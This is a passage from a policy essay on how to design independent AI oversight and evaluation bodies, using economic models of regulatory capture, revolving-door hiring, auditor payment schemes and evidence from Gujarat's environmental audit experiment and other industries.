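Making it easier to switch reduces harm by about a quarter, while a modest amount of independent testing halves it even when customers can't leave. Lower switching costs don't contribute to the good result in the last row, because a Δ of 0.42 would eliminate the harm at any switching cost.

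In this model, testing achieves nothing without a penalty, and halving the penalty raises the required Δ from 0.42 to 1.02. This is a serious limitation because few of the findings in the Belfer Center's study led to binding action. Incident reporting and liability for harm can also strengthen the developer's incentive, and liability doesn't rely on records that the developer controls.

Burnat and Davidson assume that everyone knows how risky the system is and that only the evidence of compliance is hard to get. Their model, whose numbers are illustrative, therefore leaves out McCarty's problem, where the regulator doesn't know what to require. They also warn that audits can become a ceremony that suits both the auditor and the company, in which case the audits add little to Δ.

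### One agency or several

Putting a government's testers in the same agency as the officials who can halt a model could get warnings to those officials quickly, but Foarta and Sugaya (2017), in *Unification versus Separation of Regulatory Institutions*, show how this can backfire. In their model, a regulator works to prevent a bad outcome, and an overseer can intervene, at a cost, before anyone knows whether that outcome would occur. The overseer gets an early but imperfect warning if the two share an agency, but if they are separate, it gets no warning and doesn't intervene.

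Early warnings prevent some disasters, but they also cause some needless interventions. These deny the regulator credit for good work, so it makes less effort. Suppose a disaster causes a loss of 1, an intervention causes a loss of 0.6, and the warning is wrong 10% of the time. If a separate regulator prevents disaster 80% of the time, the expected loss is 0.20. Unification would reduce this to 0.18 if the regulator worked just as hard, but would raise it to 0.22 if the regulator's success rate dropped by a tenth, to 72%.

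Intervention also hides what would have happened without it, so the government finds it harder to tell a good regulator from a bad one. This matters most when the government is unsure of the regulator's quality. In Foarta and Sugaya's model, a unified agency is therefore best when the regulator's reputation is poor or strong, and separate agencies are best when it is middling. Britain took bank supervision away from the Bank of England in 1997–98 and gave it back in 2013. Supporters of separation had argued that a central bank might be too soft on weak banks. The main reason for reversing the separation was that the Bank and the separate supervisor had failed to share information during the financial crisis.

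AI testing bodies are new and their quality is uncertain, which in this model would favour separation. But the model assumes that an overseer with no information would rather wait than intervene. If there were a 20% chance of disaster, the overseer would prefer to wait only if a disaster did less than five times as much harm as an intervention. The worst AI disasters could do far more harm than that, and an overseer without information might block everything. The government would also learn little from separation if disasters are so rare that a careless tester can go years without one. A government could keep the testers separate but require them to pass on severe warnings, which would limit needless interventions to the cases where waiting is most dangerous.

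### Technical capacity or legal protection

A creator with a limited budget and limited political support has to decide how much of each to spend on protecting an oversight body and how much on helping it find things out. The small model of the creator's choice can include both. Suppose that the body and the government both misjudge the risk because neither has the developer's information. Their error, with variance v, is the same whoever decides:

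expected loss = i²B² + p(1 − i)²d² + v

Better testing reduces v, but no level of independence (i) does. In the table, the chance of a hostile successor (p) is 0.4, the distance between that successor's policy and the creator's (d) is 0.5, and the body's typical bias (B) is 0.2. The columns use the errors from the cheap-talk example with b = 0.2, and apply to a body that shares its test results with the government.

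| Independence from government (i) | Loss with only the developer's word | Loss with a crude independent test |
|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 0.161 | 0.121 |
| Moderate (0.4) | 0.103 | 0.063 |
| Best level (0.71) | 0.089 | 0.049 |

Moderate protection saves 0.058, and the test saves 0.040. Increasing independence from moderate to the best level saves only another 0.014. So if the steps cost about the same, the creator should first secure basic legal protection, then pay for testing, and then seek stronger protection.

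Stronger protection can do harm if the body has no tests of its own. If a more independent body also moved further from the developer's views, so that b rose from 0.2 to 0.25, the developer would tell it nothing and the error would grow by 0.022, outweighing the gain of 0.014. A body with the crude test would lose nothing, because it wasn't relying on what the developer told it.

Technical capacity here means staff who can design tests, enough computing power to run them, and a right to examine the relevant systems. Agencies can share some of the expense, as European regulators share expertise. The conclusion of *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a Tobin Project book, includes cultivating diverse and independent experts among its remedies, an idea it credits to McCarty's chapter, among others.

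A hostile government can eliminate this capacity without changing the body's legal status, by freezing recruitment or cutting the computing budget. Skilled testers can find other jobs quickly, and rebuilding a team takes much longer than losing one. A creator with only enough political support for a few legal protections would probably do best to secure a multi-year budget, freedom to hire at competitive salaries and a legal right to test before trying to make the head harder to dismiss.

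## Why independence from government can increase capture

An oversight body with skilled testers and a legal right to test can find out much of what a developer knows, so the developer may want to buy its silence. *Regulatory Inertia* (Faure-Grimaud and Martimort, 2003) argues that a regulator independent of government has more opportunities to make such deals, which makes capture more expensive to prevent. But independence also makes policy steadier when governments change, so whoever creates the body has to weigh that benefit against the added cost of preventing capture.

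### The price of an honest report

Suppose the body finds a fault in a model, and reporting it would lead to safeguards that cost the developer 10. The developer would pay up to 10 to keep the fault quiet. Suppose also that half the value of a secret payment is lost because both sides have to hide it. The body's staff can then gain at most 5 by staying silent, so the creator must make honest reporting worth at least 5 to them. Economists call this gain an information rent, because people earn it by knowing something their employer doesn't.

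Salsano's *Monetary Policy Capture and Political Stabilization* presents a closely related model of central banks. If the reward for reporting is smaller than the largest possible bribe, there is still room for collusion, and a larger reward wastes money. The reward could be extra resources or a better chance of promotion. The body's creator could avoid the need for a reward by imposing the same safeguards whatever the body reported. Nobody would then have a reason to bribe it to stay silent, but its tests would be pointless.

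Harsher treatment of the developer raises the reward needed for an honest report. If the developer would lose 20 from a bad report, the necessary reward doubles to 10. Kofman and Lawarree (1993) find the same effect in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, where shareholders use auditors to check a manager. They conclude that maximum deterrence isn't desirable, even if punishments have no upper limit.

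### Deals that outlast an election

*Political Stabilization by an Independent Regulator* (Faure-Grimaud and Martimort, 2007) compares a regulator who leaves office with the party that appointed them and one who stays whoever wins. The partisan regulator can collude with the firm only after the election. The independent one can also make a deal beforehand that covers either result and spread the payments evenly. This helps the colluders because large bribes are easier to detect and lose more of their value.

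For example, suppose a payment of b is worth this much to the regulator:

value to the regulator = 0.7b − 0.02b²

A payment of 10 is still worth 5 to the regulator. Suppose also that a strict party and a lenient party are equally likely to win, and that the safeguards they would impose after a bad report would cost the developer 16 under the strict party and 4 under the lenient one. A payment of 16 is worth 6.1 to the regulator and a payment of 4 is worth 2.5, so keeping partisan regulators honest takes an average reward of 4.3. An independent regulator could accept 10 whichever party won, because silence is worth 10 to the developer on average. It therefore needs a reward of 5, and the extra 0.7 is the agency cost of independence. If the creator grants independence but leaves the reward at 4.3, the regulator can profit by hiding every fault.

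Independence also gives the strict party more reason to limit its safeguards and the lenient party less. With a partisan regulator, the strict party can add 1 to its safeguards and pay only 0.06 more in rewards, because the developer would already be paying so much that most of any added safeguards would disappear. The same step costs the lenient party 0.54. An independent regulator's reward depends on the average of the two parties' safeguards, so the step costs each party 0.30.

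The table shows the result when the parties' ideal safeguards are 16.6 and 9.4. Each party's loss is 0.05 times the squared distance from its ideal, plus the reward, which both pay as taxpayers.

| | Partisan regulator | Independent regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Strict party's safeguards | 16.0 | 13.6 |
| Lenient party's safeguards | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| Average reward | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Strict party's expected loss | 8.3 | 7.8 |
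| Lenient party's expected loss | 6.1 | 5.7 |

Before the election, both parties gain about 0.4 from independence. After it, the winner is on average 0.4 worse off than it would be with its own regulator, while the loser is 1.3 better off. A new government may therefore want to abolish the independence it supported in opposition.

In the 2007 chapter, independence raises expected social welfare even after accounting for the extra cost of preventing capture. Salsano reports the same result for central banks. In the worked example, the gain shrinks as the parties' aims converge and disappears if they agree. It also disappears if bribes of every size lose the same share of their value, because colluders then gain nothing by spreading out their payments, and the parties' policies move no closer together. The case for independence therefore depends partly on large bribes being disproportionately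 hard to hide.

*Regulatory Inertia* adds a "commitment effect," through which the current majority can influence a future government's choices. Suppose the strict party governs first, the lenient party second, and one regulator serves both. If the strict party raises its safeguards from 13.6 to 15.6, the lenient party's best choice rises from 6.4 to 6.9, because the larger payments already at stake make each additional safeguard cheaper to protect. The strict party can therefore influence its successor without passing a law to restrain it.

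Both the 2007 chapter and Salsano find that independence stabilises policy more when the parties' chances of winning an election depend on what they offer. In Salsano's simulations, voters respond more strongly to differences between the parties' policies when the central bank is independent, which may push both parties towards the middle.

Faure-Grimaud and Martimort use European merger control as their real-world example. In September 1991, the European Commission's Merger Task Force recommended blocking a merger between the aircraft makers ATR and de Havilland. The French and Italian governments objected strongly but had little power over the decision. Other critics complained that EU merger control was secretive and lax, which Faure-Grimaud and Martimort take as signs of possible capture. But a regulator can be secretive or lax for other reasons, so the case is a better example of resistance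 to governments than of collusion with firms.

### Adding capture to the creator's choice

The small model of the creator's choice balanced the body's bias (B) against the chance (p) and distance (d) of a hostile successor. Suppose capture also shifts the body's decisions by a typical amount c, and that this shift is unrelated to the body's own bias or to the successor's position. The best degree of independence becomes:

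best i = pd² / (B² + c² + pd²)

With p at 0.4, d at 1, and B and c both at 0.5, the best i falls from 0.62 to 0.44. A creator that ignored capture and stayed at 0.62 would have an expected loss of 0.25 instead of 0.22, so a moderate mistake about capture doesn't increase the loss much here.

In practice, capture usually makes a body more lenient, and a successor may push it the same way. If capture always makes the body 0.5 more lenient and the successor is lenient too, the best i is 0.40 and the expected loss rises to 0.32. If the successor is stricter than the creator, the two pressures partly cancel out, so the best i is 0.46 and the expected loss is only 0.12. The direction of capture therefore has little effect on how much independence to grant, but a large effect on the expected loss.

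The formula also treats c as fixed, but *Regulatory Inertia* implies that c grows with independence. If c rose in proportion to i, so that a half-independent body had a c of 0.5, the best i would be 0.41.

Developers can influence ministers too. If they shifted the government's decisions exactly as much as the body's, capture would do the same damage whichever one decided, and the best i would return to 0.62. So c should measure only how much more open to capture the body is than the government. A creator who expects developers to lobby its successors heavily has less reason to worry about making the body independent.

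### A second auditor

In Kofman and Lawarree's 1993 model, an internal auditor is free but may collude with the manager, while an external auditor is expensive but never colludes. The best contract may use the internal auditor routinely and send in the external one at random. An evaluator embedded at an AI developer is close to the company, like the internal auditor, though it isn't free. A visiting team could play the external role.

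Suppose one model in ten has a fault, and an honest report of it costs the developer 10 in safeguards. A visiting team checks a random half of the models that the embedded evaluator reports as fault-free, and a developer caught hiding a fault pays for the safeguards plus a fine of 10. The developer then gains nothing on average from hiding a fault, so the evaluator no longer needs the reward of 5. Dropping the reward saves 0.5 per model, but the checks require 0.45 visits per model, so they save money only if each visit costs less than about 1.1.

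Rewards often cost less than visits because the creator pays them only when there is bad news, while nearly all visits check honest reports. But many public bodies can't pay a bonus for each fault found, and doing so might also tempt evaluators to exaggerate. Kofman and Lawarree assume that the external auditor is honest. That may not hold in such a small field, where a visiting team may hope to win the embedded role next year.

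Preventing all collusion may not be worthwhile. In Kofman and Lawarree (1996), *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, the creator can't tell honest auditors from dishonest ones, so it has to reward both for refusing bribes. If one auditor in five would take a bribe and the reward is 5, deterrence costs 5 per fault, while tolerating collusion leaves one fault in five hidden. Deterrence is then worthwhile only if a hidden fault does more than 25 in harm. The most dangerous AI faults would probably exceed that threshold, but minor ones may not.

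A creator can also divide the work among several bodies. *Separation of regulators against collusive behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows that splitting tasks and monitoring methods among corruptible regulators can reduce their freedom to collude. For example, one body might test a model for help with cyber-attacks and another for help with biological weapons, so that neither could sell a clean report on the whole model. But the developer would have to deal with more evaluators, and the bodies might fail to share warnings.

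### A sceptic who can be persuaded

An overseer chosen to resist capture needs more than a dislike of the company. In *Regulatory capture and quality*, the best overseer starts out more opposed to the company but is open to its information. Both traits matter because a company has no reason to produce evidence for an overseer who would approve anyway or who would never approve.

Suppose releasing a model is worth 10 to its developer, the model has a 70% chance of being safe, and a study costing 2 would settle whether it is. If the overseer would approve the model without the study, or refuse it regardless of the result, the developer skips the study and nobody learns whether the model is safe. But if the overseer refuses by default and approves when given good evidence of safety, the developer runs the study, because its expected gain is 5 (70% of 10, minus the cost of 2).

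A lenient office did best in the earlier example based on McCarty's model, where the developer could proceed without approval. Here the developer needs the overseer's permission, so it has to supply evidence. A sceptical overseer therefore works better when it can block a release than when it can only ask for information. An overseer that is sceptical but open to persuasion could look captured to outsiders, because it would approve most models on evidence from the companies that built them.

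### When a job replaces a bribe

A company can also reward leniency by hiring the people who used to check it. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) models a company that repeatedly seeks approval for new products. Each time, a new expert tests the product for the regulator and then leaves to work elsewhere. The experts can sometimes hide evidence of danger, but they can't invent it.

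If the company hires lenient experts on generous pay, later experts notice and expect the same treatment. The company keeps rewarding leniency because experts would stop being lenient if it failed to do so even once. Secret bribes can't build this reputation, since later experts don't know whether the company paid. The company and the expert don't need to make a deal, and protecting whistleblowers does little good when there is no deal to expose. The company can always say it hired the expert for their skills.

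In the numerical example behind De Chiara and Schwarz's charts, a product is worth 20 to the company. It is unsafe half the time, and an unsafe product causes damage of 30. Experts can hide evidence of danger in a fifth of cases, at a personal cost of 0.5. If the company values each period at 0.9 times the one before, it can credibly offer lenient experts up to 2.8 more than their normal pay.

That figure depends on how long the company expects to deal with the agency. If the agency had only a 50% chance of surviving each period, the most the company could credibly offer would drop to 1.1. Insulation that helps an agency last longer can therefore make it easier to capture, because the company gets more from a reputation for rewarding leniency.

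The regulator can pay a bonus of 2.3 for reports of danger, ban all experts from joining the industry, or ban only those who reported no danger. The table applies the paper's formulas to the same case, assuming that each unit of bonus costs society one unit in waste. Experts who join the industry also bring useful knowledge, worth either 1 or 3.

| Policy | Social benefit if expertise is worth 1 | Social benefit if expertise is worth 3 |
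|---|---|---|
| Tolerate capture | 9.95 | 11.95 |
| Bonus for reporting danger | 9.84 | 11.84 |
| Ban on all industry jobs | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Ban only after a clean report | 10.50 | 11.50 |

The conditional ban is the best policy when expertise is worth 1. When expertise is worth 3, tolerating capture is best, but only slightly, because any ban keeps too many skilled people out of the industry. If an unsafe product caused damage of 35 instead of 30, tolerating capture would yield only 11.45 and the bonus would be the best policy. The value of AI expertise is a reason to avoid bans, but serious AI failures could do enough damage to outweigh it.

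A conditional ban would also be awkward to apply to AI evaluations, which often contain good and bad news about the same model. An evaluator who wanted an industry job might exaggerate a danger to avoid the ban, so other experts would need to be able to review the evidence. The company might even neglect safety so that it could hire more of the people who tested its products. But the ban would also encourage experts to look hard for problems. De Chiara and Schwarz note that US procurement officials already face a temporary version, which bars them from taking pay from a contractor after awarding it a contract above a certain size.

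Many countries instead impose a cooling-off period, during which former officials can't join the industry they regulated. De Chiara and Schwarz would apply it only to officials whose reports favoured the company. They doubt that the same length suits every agency, and warn that a badly chosen length can leave everyone worse off. Any restriction has to cover indirect payments, because a company could otherwise reward a former evaluator through a law firm or think tank.

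### Evidence from other industries

The best evidence De Chiara and Schwarz cite is a study by Tabakovic and Wollmann, which found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the law firms they later joined. This difference was much smaller when outside events such as recessions made hiring less likely, which suggests that the prospect of a job influenced the examiners. Other inventors also cited these patents less often, a sign that the examiners had applied a lower standard.

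The prospect of a job can also make officials work harder. DeHaan and colleagues found that at the US financial regulator, lawyers who enforced the rules more aggressively were slightly more likely to move to law firms later, although those heading for jobs in Washington tended to be laxer. Kempf found that Moody's credit analysts with more accurate ratings were more likely to join the banks that sell the rated securities. But analysts who had rated a deal too generously were also more likely to join one of the banks that sold it.

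Movement from industry into government may matter more than movement out of it. In Brazilian health procurement, Barbosa and Straub found that officials who later joined suppliers had bought products at lower prices. When suppliers' employees moved into government, it bought more from their former companies and paid higher prices. An AI oversight body that restricts only its staff's later jobs could therefore miss the influence of their former employers.

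### Jobs, friendships and shares in AI

Technology companies hire heavily from government. According to a European Parliament report cited in GIS Reports' *The intricacies of regulatory capture*, about three-quarters of Google's and Meta's Brussels lobbyists in 2022 had previously worked at the European Commission or Parliament. These people are lobbyists, not safety testers, and the companies may have hired them for their contacts. De Chiara and Schwarz suggest a way to tell whether companies hire former officials for access or to reward leniency. A rule against contacting former colleagues should reduce hiring in the first case but make no difference in the second.

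Blocking one form of industry influence may also encourage another. Mahoney's *Evolution of the Regulatory Contract* argues that reforms in the early 1970s made it harder for Congress and regulated American industries to maintain their long-standing arrangements, and that jobs after government then became a more important way for industries to share their gains with officials.

Shared professional circles are harder to regulate than job offers because they can influence evaluators without anyone offering anything. METR's disclosed ties to AI company staff would exist even if none of its evaluators joined a developer. An organisation can keep people with the closest ties off an evaluation, but in a small field that may exclude the person who knows the system best. Small circles also help companies build the reputation in De Chiara and Schwarz's model, because evaluators easily hear who got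 which job.

Owning shares in a developer would influence an evaluator even if the developer had promised them nothing and they had no friends there. An evaluator with $200,000 in shares would lose $10,000 if their report lowered the share price by 5%. This conflict is the easiest of the three to remove, because a creator can require evaluators to sell their shares before they start work but can't make them give up their friends or their hopes of a better job.

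## Who chooses and pays the auditor

An evaluator with no shares in a developer and no hope of a job there may still want the developer's next contract. In most audit markets, the company being audited chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. Drawing on audits in finance, health and environmental protection, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) warned in *Outsider Oversight* that companies' control over selection and payment had compromised auditors before and could do so again in AI.

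### Why client choice favours lenient auditors

Suppose an auditor has ten equally profitable clients and finds a serious fault at one of them. Reporting the fault loses it that client, but hiding the fault loses it all ten if someone finds out. Hiding the fault is therefore more profitable when the chance of discovery is below 10%. For an auditor with only two clients, the threshold is 50%, because it has less other business to lose. Specialist AI evaluators are closer to the two-client case, since only a handful of companies build frontier models.

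One very large client has a similar effect. Arthur Andersen earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) uses the case to show how an auditor can overlook signs of fraud to keep a valuable client.

Letting a developer choose among auditors can distort the result even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each of three auditors independently has a 20% chance of missing a particular fault. A developer that hires one of them has a 20% chance of a clean report. If it can hire all three and publish only the most favorable report, the chance rises to 49%. But if all three publish, the chance that nobody reports the fault is below 1%. Several auditors are therefore an advantage as long as the developer can't choose between their reports. In practice the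 gain would be smaller, because auditors who use similar tests tend to miss the same things.

Auditors also learn what clients will pay for, and an auditor known for leniency will attract clients who want it. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind two 2026 laws on AI auditors, said she hears from evaluators, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back ...".

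### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to change these incentives comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. From 1996, Gujarat required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit by a certified auditor. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules looked strict. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The state regulator recertified teams every two years and could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports.

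Plants under the ordinary system paid an average of about $480 for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost around $800. From this gap, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) inferred in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that many auditors weren't taking all the required measurements. Plants, auditors and the regulator all agreed that the resulting reports were unreliable.

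Working with the regulator, they ran a two-year experiment on all 473 plants that were subject to these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They put 233 plants, chosen at random, under a reformed system and left the other 240 under the ordinary one. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
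3. Staff from independent engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

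In the last season of audits, the researchers also ran backchecks at plants under the ordinary system, so they could compare auditors' reports under each system with the plants' actual pollution.

| Measure | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Backcheck readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
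| How much more often auditors than backcheckers found plants within the limit, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported 93% of plants as meeting the particle limit, but 59% of the backcheck readings were above it. So many reported readings fell just under the limit that auditors were evidently making up numbers that wouldn't attract attention. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

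Some firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the reformed system than at a plant in the other system. So even if better auditors joined the reformed system, that doesn't explain the result.

About six months after the last audit visits, plants in the reformed system also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11.

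The pattern makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. In the year before the experiment, about one plant in ten had its water or electricity cut off as a penalty at least once. Honest AI audits might change developers' behaviour much less, since the Belfer Center found that evaluators' findings rarely led to binding action.

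### Which part of the reform worked

Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part of the reform separately, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Two results offer clues. When accuracy pay began in the second year, reported pollution in the reformed system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the ordinary one. The researchers didn't randomise the timing, so this estimate assumes that nothing else changed at the same time. Auditors who had recently been backchecked also became more accurate at their ordinary plants, apparently because they realised that someone might check those too.

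Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still be valuable to an auditor despite the backchecks. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could take a side payment on top of the higher fee. If auditors were assigned at random but paid the old price, they could not afford to take the measurements. This is plausible, but a government that copied only one part of the reform would be guessing at the effect.

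Auditors in the ordinary system fabricated readings despite certification, compulsory rotation and the threat of being struck off, which are common proposals for AI auditing. But the regulator barely reviewed the reports because it assumed they were worthless, so the same rules might work better under a regulator that enforced them.

### What would differ for AI

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, a large enough pool for random assignment to be useful. But perhaps only a few evaluators can test a frontier model for a specialised danger such as help with biological weapons. If there were three, a developer would get each one about a third of the time, so both sides would have reason to stay on good terms, and conflicts of interest might rule out one of the three. Random assignment would also suit short visits better than embedded evaluators,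 who need time to learn how a company works and would take that knowledge with them when reassigned.

An AI finding is also harder to re-measure than a reading in Gujarat, where backcheckers took the same kind of sample at the same outlet with the same equipment. A model's behaviour can depend on how a request is worded, which tools the model has and how hard evaluators try to draw out its abilities. Results also vary by chance. If a model misbehaves in 2% of trials and two honest teams each run 100 trials, there is about a 23% chance that only one team will see any misbehaviour. Both teams would then lose any bonus for agreement, and auditors might learn to report whatever they expected the other team to find.

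Some of this is fixable. Larger samples reduce the role of chance, and a developer could keep a frozen copy of the model and full test records so that a second team can repeat the work. An overseer could also plant a fault. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman in which an employer secretly changes something and watches whether the monitor reports it. They considered this unnecessary in Gujarat, where pollution varied enough by itself. It could be practical with AI, because a developer can train a version of a model with a known flaw and an overseer can slip it in among the versions that auditors test. A missed flaw would be evidence about the auditor, though the test wouldn't show how well the auditor finds faults that nobody has thought of.

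### Credit ratings and company accounts

Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that sold bonds paid the agencies that rated them, and could look for the agency offering the best rating. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that try to isolate the effect of payment. In one, Griffin and Tang compared two teams at one agency that rated the same kind of security, built from bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued them. The gap between the teams predicted which securities the agency would later downgrade, so the agency apparently had the knowledge to issue more accurate ratings.

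Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. The two agencies may have differed in other ways, but those differences wouldn't obviously grow with the amount of business at stake.

The reforms that followed mostly left sellers free to choose their rating agency. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement under which sellers would pay the agencies up front. An agency could then earn something even if its rating disappointed the seller, but the seller could still choose a different agency next time. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 restricted the other services that rating agencies could sell to the companies they rated.

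After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put the auditors of listed American companies under a new non-profit corporation, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which decides who may audit, investigates failures and sets fines. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had a conflict of interest because it also sold Enron consulting, and the Act limited the consulting and other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit. Three former heads of the US securities regulator argued that companies should have to change auditors periodically, but Congress didn't adopt this.

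Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a strong supervisor oversees auditors, but companies still hire and pay them, so the law provides no evidence of what happens when clients lose that choice. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. The American audit board has far more power over auditors than Gujarat's regulator chose to use, which is a reason to expect better results, but the evidence for removing the client's choice comes mainly from the Gujarat experiment. Accrediting and supervising AI evaluators would resemble Sarbanes-Oxley, in that AI companies would still choose and pay their evaluators.

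### Paying auditors to stay vigilant

A government that took over paying auditors could still reward the wrong thing. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which the government licenses private regulators and every AI company must use one, much as in Ball's proposal. Each regulator decides whether to spend 1 unit on good detection methods. Companies see this decision and then choose whether to develop their systems safely. Regulators that spend the unit catch an unsafe company 60% of the time, and the others never do.

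Bova and colleagues compare two ways for the government to pay a regulator. Under a "bounty incentive", the government pays only when the regulator catches an unsafe company. Under a "vigilant incentive", the government always pays, but takes the money back if the regulator misses an unsafe company. The table shows results from their formulas with a payment of 1.2.

| How companies behave | Bounty, careful regulator | Bounty, careless regulator | Vigilant, careful regulator | Vigilant, careless regulator |
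|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is careful | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |

The middle row matters most because a careful regulator there makes every company behave safely, so it catches no one and earns no bounty. Under the vigilant incentive, it keeps 1.2, which covers the cost of its methods.

Bova and colleagues then simulate 50 regulators and 50 companies that tend to copy their more successful peers. Under bounties, regulators stop investing and companies take the same risks as they would with no regulators. Under vigilant incentives, many but not all regulators invest. Once companies are safe whatever the regulator does, as in the last row, a regulator can save money by becoming careless, and unsafe companies may then return.

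In Bova and colleagues' main case, a detection rate of about 60% works best, because a higher one would also slow down companies whose risks are worth taking. They prefer the private market to a single government regulator for a similar reason. Private regulators give up where they can't deter anyone, and in the model those are mostly cases where society wants speed. This is much less attractive if an AI disaster would mainly hurt outsiders. Bova and colleagues accept that large harms to outsiders would justify higher payments and better detection, with less concern about over-regulation.

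The scheme also needs a government that can discover what the regulators missed. In the model it always does. If it discovers only a fraction d of the misses, careful work pays in the middle row only when:

payment × d > cost of careful work

If the cost is 1 and one case in five is rechecked, as in Gujarat, the payment has to exceed 5 instead of 1. A fine for missed faults could replace part of the payment, but Bova and colleagues concede that few firms may want a business in which one failure could ruin them.

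The reward for reporting a fault protects against bribery after the auditor has found something, but it gives the auditor no reason to look hard where its reputation has already made companies careful. It also tempts the auditor to exaggerate. Gujarat's accuracy pay avoided both problems, since an auditor could earn the top rate as easily at a clean plant as at a dirty one. For AI, a steady fee that the auditor forfeits if later evidence exposes a missed fault would probably be closer to the right design, provided someone looks for that evidence.

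### Who could withdraw the money

In the simplest arrangement, the developer pays the auditor and can replace it. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October 2026 that experts doubted evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Anthropic's partners at the time were METR, SecureBio and Faculty, which is Accenture's AI business. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic requires evaluators to hold no shares in it and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Losing an audit fee would hurt a small specialist but barely affect a consulting group of Accenture's size. However, Accenture also has an arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools, which gives it a second reason to stay on good terms with the company. Sarbanes-Oxley restricted the other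 business auditors could do with their clients because of similar conflicts.

A levy is a compulsory charge on developers, so no single developer can stop paying because it dislikes a finding. Congress funded the audit oversight board through a similar fee on listed companies and gave the securities regulator the power to approve the board's budget. The legislature can still abolish a levy, and whoever approves the budget can cut it, so a levy replaces dependence on the developer with some dependence on government.

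A pooled fund can work without a law. Koivula and Tlaie proposed in July 2025 that leading AI companies each pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, into a common fund. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Because contributions are tied to capital spending, the fund would grow with the industry, much as a levy would. The proposal would also rotate assessors and create a protected channel for reporting interference.

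If five companies contributed equally and one left over a report it disliked, the fund would lose 20% of its income and could spread the loss across all its assessors. Under a direct contract, the assessor who wrote the report might lose all its income. The fund protects assessors less if the companies share an interest in lenient ones, because they could all threaten to leave or press for a say in who runs it. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, provide the first money, which would give the companies some influence over the fund's design.

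Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed having companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators. For now, Anthropic still selects its own evaluators. Pooling the money would lose much of its benefit if each developer still chose its evaluator, because the evaluator would need to please the developer to get the next assignment. In Gujarat, the companies being audited neither chose nor paid their auditors. A California proposal would have the state assign AI auditors.

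Auditors can avoid developers' money altogether by relying on philanthropy. METR takes no payment from AI companies and is funded mainly by donations from sources that include foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute. According to its *Updates* page, it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, more than a single company would pay into the proposed fund in a year. METR has also tightened its rules on donors. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, its founder said it was open to gifts from AI company employees who were not senior decision-makers, if such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* page now rules out donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies.

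Donors can also leave, and an evaluator may depend on a few large ones as much as on a large client. Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI and builds benchmarks, received $22.7 million from the funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Support us* page. The same funder had given it $8.5 million in April 2025. Donors who give because they fear AI may like alarming results, and an evaluator that depends on them has some reason to produce such results. Having many donors reduces this pressure only if they don't all share the same views.

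When public budgets pay for audits, ministers and legislators make the funding decisions. In *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem*, the US telecommunications agency NTIA favoured more federal support for independent AI auditing, including research money, computing power and help with access to systems. It also wanted the government to build its own testing capacity. But public money doesn't guarantee a good audit. Raji and colleagues note that the US standards agency tested facial recognition systems for years without measuring how error rates differed between demographic groups, until outside researchers had shown that the differences were large.

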